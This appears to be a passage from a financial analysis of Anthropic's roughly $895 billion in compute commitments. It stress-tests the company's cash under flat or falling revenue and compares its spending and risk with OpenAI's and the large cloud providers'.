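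Anthropic pays suppliers only as they deliver. If a data centre opens six months late, Anthropic's payments for it also start six months late, but the company has to manage without the compute until then.

Payments rise steeply after the first year. Subtracting the first year's $70.7 billion from the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 leaves $380.9 billion for the 39 months starting in October 2027, or about $117 billion a year. The $449 billion due after 2030 averages $30 billion a year over 15 years. Payments will probably be well above that average in the early 2030s, because the Google and Microsoft contracts end in 2033.

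### What customers have promised

Anthropic's customers have committed to very little future spending. Most of the company's revenue comes from usage fees, and many customers can cut back at short notice. If a bank halved its use of Claude in January, it would owe Anthropic half as much in February, but Anthropic would still owe Amazon the same amount.

In June, Anthropic had $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, which would cover less than eight weeks of the $70.7 billion bill. The money may also arrive irregularly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that customers' usage affects when Anthropic can record the revenue.

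Customers have so far bought more, but they are also free to bargain for lower prices. If a competitor's lower prices forced Anthropic to cut its own by a fifth, and customers didn't use more as a result, its revenue would fall by a fifth while its compute bill stayed the same.

Anthropic may also have to turn away some revenue. According to Cape Fear Advisors, customers who violated Anthropic's usage policy accounted for an estimated 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion.

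Anthropic acknowledges the mismatch in its filing, warning investors that it must expand revenue rapidly and that spending on compute may not produce any growth. Amodei's unstated premise, that the bill stays fixed when revenue falls short, is therefore true of most of Anthropic's actual contracts.

### Whether any hedge exists

Anthropic has several forms of protection against the spending commitments it has signed, which are much smaller than the hypothetical trillion-dollar order that Amodei said no hedge could cover.

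Anthropic may never have to pay about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, because those contracts depend on conditions that have not yet been met or include a right to terminate. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) lists the conditions, which include the supplier securing financing, a site and regulatory approval. The remaining $682 billion or so is on firmer terms.

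These conditions are a poor substitute for a right to cancel. Anthropic could be released from a contract if Nscale failed to find a lender, but not if Claude sold poorly. The conditions may still help if demand for AI fell everywhere, because lenders would probably stop financing new data centres and Anthropic would be released from contracts it no longer wanted.

Anthropic has more control over a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips in dedicated data centres instead of renting a finished cloud service. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Adding that to the table above would probably double-count some of the money, because Broadcom is also leasing chips to Anthropic.

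Under this programme, Anthropic reserves buildings and electricity early but delays committing to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to the filing, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. Chips are most of the cost, and accounted for about 70% of the debt that Epoch AI linked to Anthropic's earlier building programme.

Waiting to order the chips shortens the lead time, so an error in the growth forecast has less time to compound. But the chips may be scarce or expensive by then, and Anthropic might have to pay extra, as it did for SpaceX's compute in the summer of 2026.

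Anthropic also had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September, according to Sean, and it could borrow another $14.8 billion under existing credit lines.

Anthropic then nearly doubled its savings by selling shares. In the amendment of 10 November, it planned to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $59 billion at the middle of that range. Ten days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.1 billion shares at $83 and received $91.6 billion before fees. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price. Added to what Anthropic had in September, this made about $250 billion, or three and a half times the next year's bill.

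The $117.6 billion Anthropic raised is more than half of the $200 billion annual shortfall that Amodei, in his $800 billion case, had said nothing could cover. He was too pessimistic about how much investors would pay for shares in a fast-growing AI company. But they bought these shares just after Anthropic's run-rate had passed $80 billion, and a company with disappointing growth could not count on investors to do the same.

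### Financing that may fail

Several suppliers have offered to finance Anthropic. Google has offered up to $20 billion, Amazon up to $15 billion and Broadcom $42 billion. Together, the offers would pay for more than a year of compute, but they come with conditions.

Google's money is the least reliable in a bad year. Zinner reports that Google can defer it if Anthropic misses targets for its revenue over the previous 12 months, which Anthropic says it has always exceeded. The amount also falls by as much as $10 billion if Google uses an option to buy shares alongside the public offering. Google was among the buyers in November, so less may now be available.

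Amazon releases its money $5 billion at a time as Anthropic meets milestones for compute capacity. A delay at a data centre could therefore hold up the financing as well as the compute.

Broadcom's loans would cover the rent on the chips it leases to Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest is added to the debt and compounds instead of being due in cash. If Anthropic drew the whole $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Deferring the interest would help a company that expected to recover but leave a struggling one deeper in debt.

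Anthropic warns that some of its suppliers rely on outside lenders to build what they have promised, and that capacity may arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all if those lenders cut back their lending. The technology analyst Nick Patience wrote on 19 November that Lambda had already missed a lease deadline, which allows Anthropic to end its $34.9 billion contract with the company, and that Nscale had not yet found financing for up to $44.6 billion of capacity.

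Lenders were becoming more selective. The bonds of CoreWeave, another company that rents out AI chips, yielded around 15%, and Nvidia said that its support for such companies would be "disciplined and selective". Elon Musk had written in October that debt markets were almost closed to companies whose only substantial revenue came from AI data centres. Musk has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with those companies, but the high yield on CoreWeave's bonds is consistent with his claim.

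This is a worse outcome for Anthropic than a general slump, because its customers still wanted more compute than it had. Patience cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% of those using ChatGPT. If Lambda and Nscale both dropped out, Anthropic's future bills would fall by almost $80 billion, but it would have to find that capacity elsewhere or turn more customers away.

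### A stress test for the year to September 2027

If Anthropic stopped growing, its revenue of $17.0 billion a quarter would come to about $68 billion a year. That is slightly less than the $70.7 billion it owes on its commitments, and it would also have to pay its employees.

Anthropic's third-quarter results give an estimate of its other costs. Leaving out stock awards and the donation charges, it had an adjusted operating profit of $2.46 billion, which implies costs of about $14.5 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up $9.9 billion of that, leaving $4.6 billion for salaries and everything else, or about $18.5 billion a year at the same rate. Anthropic would therefore need about $89 billion for the year to September 2027, and if revenue stayed flat it would be $21 billion short.

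The $70.7 billion seems to include only part of the short-term compute. Of the $69.8 billion reported in the first amendment, Cape Fear Advisors attributed about $45.8 billion to longer-term compute. Another $4.3 billion was for the contracts that were conditional or open to termination. That leaves about $20 billion, which is close to what Anthropic would owe SpaceX if it gave notice on both agreements as soon as it could. If it kept all of SpaceX's compute until September 2027, it would pay roughly $15 billion more, and the gap with flat revenue would grow to $36 billion. The table below leaves out this extra $15 billion because a company that had stopped growing would presumably give notice.

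The later year in the table is an average year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, with a compute bill of $117 billion and the same $18.5 billion of other costs. The revenue figures of $82 billion and $194 billion are Cape Fear Advisors' projections for slower and faster growth over the year to September 2027. The lowest revenue figure is half of the third-quarter rate and represents a year in which customers leave. In each row, revenue stays constant and the starting balance is $250 billion in cash and short-term investments.

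| Annual revenue | Year to September 2027 | Months the cash would last | Average later year | Months the remaining cash would last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $34 billion | $55 billion short | 54 | $102 billion short | 23 |
| $68 billion | $21 billion short | 140 | $68 billion short | 40 |
| $82 billion | $8 billion short | About 400 | $54 billion short | 54 |
| $194 billion | $104 billion left over | | $58 billion left over | |

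None of the scenarios in the table would bankrupt Anthropic in the first year. Even with no revenue, it could pay its bills for about 26 months. The surpluses in the last row are too large, because a company growing that fast would hire more people and buy more compute.

The later years are more dangerous. If revenue stayed at $68 billion, Anthropic would reach the end of 2030 with about $7 billion left. The bills will probably be below average in 2028 and above average in 2030, but the total is the same, so the final balance is too. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, the money would run out around August 2029.

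These dates would be much earlier without the $117.6 billion that the share sale brought in. A company with flat revenue would then have run out of money in the middle of 2029.

The conditional contracts could matter as much. If none of them went ahead, and all their payments had been due before 2031, the average later bill would drop from $117 billion to about $53 billion. Anthropic would then be only $3 billion a year short if its revenue stayed flat. This is the most favourable case, because some of the payments may be due after 2030 and Anthropic can't choose which conditions fail.

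The test leaves out any new borrowing and the interest on Anthropic's savings. It also assumes that Anthropic would keep spending as usual while its money ran out. The company could instead cut salaries and other costs, and it would have several years to renegotiate with its suppliers.

### Whether this departs from the February argument

Patel could fairly ask what happened to Amodei's caution. In February 2026, when Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $14 billion, Amodei was warning against ordering too much computing power. Nine months later, the company had commitments worth 11 times its annualized revenue, which was more than it could pay without growing.

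However, Anthropic needs much less growth than the company in Amodei's example, which had to grow tenfold two years in a row. To cover its costs from revenue alone, Anthropic would have to take in an average of about $136 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. Starting from October's run-rate of $81 billion, that requires growth of about 22% a year, or 28% if its other costs double.

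The size of the order also fits what Amodei told Patel. In his example of a healthy AI company, compute costs two thirds of revenue, so a bill of $117 billion a year would go with revenue of about $176 billion, the low end of the "hundreds of billions, not trillions" he said he was preparing for. The bill is also close to Patel's guess of $100 billion of compute a year by 2027 or 2028, although Amodei had answered that the numbers were too small. He may have been including orders Anthropic had not yet signed. Mowshowitz expects the company to need more compute than it has contracted for.

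So Anthropic applied the same argument to a larger company. It signed most of the big cloud contracts after its revenue had started to jump, and its annualized revenue now exceeds next year's computing bill. In Amodei's example, the annual bill was a hundred times the revenue the company had when it ordered the computing power.

The larger company is harder to rescue, though, because the amount investors can supply doesn't grow with it. If Anthropic's revenue stayed flat, it would need about $68 billion in each of the later years, slightly more than the $65 billion it raised in its May 2026 funding round.

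Anthropic now seems to pass Amodei's 10th percentile test. After the share sale, it could survive four years without growth, and so little growth is probably below the 10th percentile for a company that grew by 14% in October. Before the sale, four years without growth would have bankrupted it unless it cut costs, renegotiated or raised more money. Its protection therefore came partly from ordering cautiously and partly from investors willing to pay $83 a share.

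### Fixed bills and slowing down

Amodei has urged the whole AI industry to slow down. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless its competitors do too. Anthropic's explanation, as he reads it, is that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to speed up its own research. He doesn't attribute Anthropic's position to its compute contracts, though a company with $70.7 billion of bills in the next year might seem unable to slow down.

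The question matters in practice because Anthropic told investors in its first amendment, as Rijo quotes it, that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Meeting that definition could bring extra safety rules into force.

Anthropic's contracts fixed its bills, so training fewer models during a slowdown would not reduce what it owed suppliers. It could give some of the unused research compute to customers, who were still running into usage limits in November, so a short pause might raise its revenue at first. If the pause instead held revenue flat for three months, Anthropic would be about $5 billion short, or 2% of its savings.

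A long pause by Anthropic alone would be much more expensive, because customers could move to a competitor with better models, with little or no notice, while Anthropic's bills kept rising. If every company paused, customers would have no better models to switch to. The contracts therefore give Anthropic another reason to prefer an industry-wide slowdown to a unilateral one.

An industry-wide slowdown could still delay everyone's revenue by a year. Amodei said such a delay would bankrupt a company that had bought compute for tenfold growth, so that company would have strong reason to oppose a slowdown. A year without growth would cost Anthropic about $21 billion, which it can afford because it ordered less compute.

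## How other AI companies' spending compares

Amodei also told Patel that some of Anthropic's competitors seemed to be buying compute without understanding the risk. He said they might be "YOLOing", slang for taking a reckless chance because "you only live once". He had the impression that some of them "have not written down the spreadsheet" and were "just doing stuff because it sounds cool".

Amodei did not name any company in his remark, but The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* calls it a likely jab at OpenAI. OpenAI had announced deals in 2025 for more than 30 gigawatts of compute, while Anthropic was reportedly planning at least ten gigawatts.

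### Spending less and planning better

Amodei said Anthropic spent somewhat less than some competitors and planned more carefully. When he spoke of behaving responsibly, he meant only the planning, since he also said that Anthropic was buying about as much as the biggest players.

In early 2026, OpenAI's planned spending looked more than "somewhat" larger than Anthropic's. Parekh (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* that around December 2025 Anthropic told investors it would spend $180 billion on renting servers through 2029. That is about $45 billion a year. A week after Amodei's interview came out, OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030, or $120 billion a year. Unless Anthropic had already raised its plan, it was preparing to spend less than half as much a year as OpenAI.

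The gap then narrowed quickly. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counted $730.4 billion in signed compute contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic in mid-November. Anthropic's own total is $900.9 billion, but only about half of that is due by the end of 2030. OpenAI expects to have spent at least $750 billion by then.

### OpenAI's reasons for buying more

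US Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter to OpenAI that the company had committed to spending roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years. She described its stated strategy as building as much infrastructure as possible because it expects demand to grow.

Sam Altman defended the strategy in a post on X in November 2025. He thought OpenAI was more likely to end up with too little compute than too much, and that having too little would hurt it more. Large data centres also take a long time to build, so the company had to start before the revenue arrived. Amodei worries about the same delay but reaches the opposite conclusion, because he thinks buying too much is the worse mistake.

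OpenAI argued in *Scaling AI for everyone* (27 February 2026) that demand is "surging across consumers, developers, and businesses", and that meeting it takes compute, distribution and capital. The company announced $110 billion of new investment the same day, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

OpenAI had presented its $600 billion target a week earlier as a more moderate plan. Its previous plan of $1.4 trillion over eight years came to $175 billion a year, so the new target reduced annual spending by about a third. In July, Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported a higher forecast of $750 billion. A presentation that OpenAI prepared the same month for a computing deal put the total at about $856 billion, or $171 billion a year, almost the original rate, according to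 Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan cautions that the $856 billion covers infrastructure as well as compute, so part of the increase may be due to a change of definition.

### Whether OpenAI could survive a late year

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, including $19.18 billion for research and development. Its operating loss was $20.92 billion. These figures come from audited documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified (Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*).

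In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, or $1.32 for each dollar of its revenue, and it also rented compute from other suppliers. Anthropic spent about $1.60 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic was the smaller company, but it wasn't obviously more cautious for its size.

OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion (The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). But according to Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026), its run-rate at the end of November was about $50 billion, the same as two months before and about 20% below the company's own forecast. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, which Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) says is 80% more than it had predicted at the start of the year. It still had $130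 billion on its balance sheet.

According to the July presentation, OpenAI expected its revenue to grow from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year. At that rate, a one-year delay would leave OpenAI with 57% of its planned revenue, compared with 10% in Amodei's example, where revenue grows tenfold a year.

But OpenAI's plan has much less room for error than that suggests. If revenue rose smoothly, it would total about $760 billion over the five years, less than the $856 billion for compute and infrastructure. OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion in that time. Subtracting the $45 billion for 2026 and the $130 billion it already has leaves more than $100 billion to raise by the end of 2030, even if everything went to plan. If revenue stayed flat in 2027 and then grew by 77% a year, OpenAI would take in about $314 billion less, so it would have to raise more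 than $400 billion or cut its orders. Amodei's warning therefore applies even to a company that expects far less than tenfold growth.

OpenAI gave investors forecasts of revenue, compute and cash through 2030, so it clearly has a spreadsheet. If Amodei meant OpenAI, his charge was literally wrong. A fairer criticism would be that OpenAI kept raising its spending forecast while its revenue and cash forecasts proved too optimistic. Anthropic's forecasts for 2026 were further off than OpenAI's, but its customers paid it more than it expected.

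### Next year's bill compared with revenue

Dividing a company's compute payments due in the next year by its current run-rate revenue would show how much it depends on growth. Anthropic has published these figures, but OpenAI has not, and outside estimates of its compute payments differ widely.

PitchBook, which collects data on private businesses, puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2027 at $35 billion in *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026). The investor Tomasz Tunguz estimates $50 billion. Another PitchBook report, *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026), says OpenAI's contract with Oracle alone requires $60 billion a year from 2027.

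The last column of the table compares each company's bill with its cash, which is about $250 billion for Anthropic after its share sale and $130 billion for OpenAI.

| Company and source of the estimate | Due in the next year | Run-rate revenue | Bill per dollar of revenue | Years of the bill that cash would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, its own filing | $70.7 billion | $81 billion | $0.87 | 3.5 |
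| OpenAI, PitchBook's lower estimate | $35 billion | $50 billion | $0.70 | 3.7 |
| OpenAI, Tunguz | $50 billion | $50 billion | $1.00 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI, Oracle contract alone | $60 billion | $50 billion | $1.20 | 2.2 |

The two lower estimates for OpenAI are probably too low. PitchBook and Tunguz put OpenAI's bill for 2026 at $14–15 billion, but it paid Microsoft more than that in 2025. The Oracle figure may be too high for 2027, because most of the six gigawatts that OpenAI ordered from Oracle are still in development, and suppliers often don't charge until they deliver.

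The revenue figures aren't quite comparable either. The research firm Sacra explains that when a customer buys through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and treats the partner's share as an expense. For some such sales, OpenAI counts only the part it keeps. If partners kept a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, for example, excluding their share would raise its ratio from 0.87 to 0.97.

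The companies may also differ in how easily they could cancel their contracts. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, while most of OpenAI's have no disclosed cancellation terms. PitchBook believes OpenAI's commitments "do not flex downward", but confirming this would require seeing the contracts.

So the table can't show that OpenAI has taken on a larger bill relative to its size. The companies differ more clearly in how much they lose before their larger bills come due. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in OpenAI's latest quarter. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million.

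### Business customers and margins

Amodei argued that Anthropic could forecast more safely because it sells mainly to businesses, whose spending he called "less fickle" than consumers', and because it has better margins.

OpenAI's customer retention figures support the first reason. PitchBook puts its retention of business customers at 88%, while 41% of its subscribers leave within a year. A company that sold only to businesses would keep a much larger share of its customers each year.

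However, a business can remain a customer and spend much less. Companies that use models through a programming interface can switch to a different model almost immediately. Huxiu estimates that GPT-6.2 attracted 5.9% of spending through these interfaces, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release two months earlier. It also reports that consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI had expected in the fourth quarter. Anthropic is exposed to the same switching because most of its revenue comes from usage fees.

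Selling to consumers has the advantage of spreading revenue across many customers. ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in December 2026, and losing any one of them would not damage OpenAI. Anthropic depends more on a small number of heavy users.

Amodei's claim about margins was hard to support when he made it. OpenAI's audited accounts imply a gross margin of about 43% for 2025, although PitchBook gives 33%, counting the cost of about $2.9 billion for serving people who don't pay. Dwarkesh Patel's estimate for Anthropic for that year is 40%, so its margin might have been slightly better or slightly worse than OpenAI's.

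By the middle of 2026, Anthropic had a much larger buffer. It took in about $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and spent $2.4 billion serving customers, which left 85 cents of each dollar before it paid cloud partners their share. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for 2026.

Under the newsvendor formula, a company with a thinner margin should order enough computing power to meet a lower percentile of its demand forecast. OpenAI has been ordering more than Anthropic on a thinner margin, which makes sense only if it is more optimistic about demand or expects a benefit from size that the formula leaves out.

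### Companies with other sources of profit

The largest technology companies were spending far more than either. In February 2026 Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion, as Ma reports. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter ran at about $40 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic mostly pays rent for the current year, while the larger companies are buying buildings and machines that last several years.

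These companies can survive errors that would ruin an AI developer. Suppose an AI developer and a company that also has an advertising business each owe $100 billion a year for compute, but each earns only $10 billion of the AI revenue that was supposed to pay for it. Both are $90 billion short. If the advertising business generates $150 billion of cash, the company that owns it can cover the shortfall and have $60 billion left, though its shareholders would be unhappy. The AI developer would have to find the $90 billion from savings, or from investors who knew its revenue had just fallen 90% short of its forecast.

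Buying another dollar of compute barely changes the chance of bankruptcy for the company with the advertising business, so it can order close to the most profitable amount, while the developer has to order less. It also has more uses for spare machines, such as search, advertising or its cloud customers, and it can build less next year if this year goes badly.

The big companies could still lose money if the AI developers' forecasts are wrong, because they are building some of these data centres for the developers. AIStockWire counts $248 billion of contracts between Amazon and the two developers, more than Amazon's capital budget for 2026, and about $300 billion for Microsoft, mostly from OpenAI. If both developers cut back, Amazon could be left with data centres they no longer needed, but it would probably write off some of the cost and stay in business.

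### Whether the largest buyer wins

Altman could answer that caution doesn't protect a company from a competitor with better models. A company with more compute can train larger models and serve more customers, and it leaves less compute for everyone else. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said supply could meet only about 70% of demand, and that OpenAI still considered itself very short of compute in September. While compute is that scarce, a company that buys too much should be able to rent out the surplus, which makes a large order less dangerous.

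The results for 2026 don't support this argument so far. In September, Parekh found that OpenAI planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, while Anthropic had signed for at least 14.8. Yet Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about 1.7 times OpenAI's. OpenAI also had a great deal of compute when it released GPT-6.2, but customers didn't like the model. Most of the compute OpenAI has ordered hasn't arrived yet, though, so its strategy can't be tested until the late 2020s.

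Anthropic also seems to take the argument seriously. By September, reporters had tallied its deals at $517 billion, nearly three times the server spending it had projected to investors nine months earlier. But it placed most of the large orders after its revenue had started to jump.

OpenAI also has to stay in business long enough to benefit from its compute. According to Huxiu, the company cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November. If investors remain reluctant, OpenAI may have to give up some of the compute its strategy depends on.

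### Who would bear the losses

If an AI developer went bankrupt, its shareholders would probably lose most or all of their investment. OpenAI's shareholders include Microsoft (roughly 27%), SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon. Anthropic's include many of the same companies and, since November, the public.

OpenAI has few lenders of its own. The Next Web's *OpenAI's suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* reports that it had no debt at the end of March and spent only $46 million on capital projects that quarter. But it had around $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for compute. Its suppliers borrow to build the data centres, which they own, so they would bear much of the loss if OpenAI couldn't pay.

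Oracle is especially exposed. OpenAI accounts for about $300 billion of the $638 billion of contracted work that Oracle has yet to deliver. 鲍 and 张 report that Oracle's capital spending had pushed its free cash flow to minus $23.7 billion and that it planned to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders. CoreWeave, which has about $104 billion of orders, also depends on borrowing. If OpenAI alone failed, these companies could probably rent the space to someone else, perhaps Anthropic. If demand for AI fell everywhere, they would have half-empty buildings and still owe their lenders.

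Chip makers have also taken on some of the risk. Nvidia agreed in August to back the first phase of an OpenAI data-centre project in Ohio with up to $105 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* explains that Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt behind Anthropic's leased chips. Without a guarantee, a lender could seize the chips, but they would be worth much less in a slump. Nvidia could lose money on its guarantee and its OpenAI shares in the same year it lost one of its largest customers.

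Cape Fear Advisors calculates in *OpenAI, adding it up* that about half of OpenAI's 2025 costs went to Microsoft, so if OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose a large customer as well as its investment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a November 2025 post that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should be allowed to fail if it made a mistake it couldn't fix.

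Suppliers' shareholders can lose money long before an AI developer misses a payment. AI stocks fell in October after a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, 2026). On 4 December, after news that OpenAI's growth had stalled, CoreWeave's shares fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%, though Nvidia's chief executive had also faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat.
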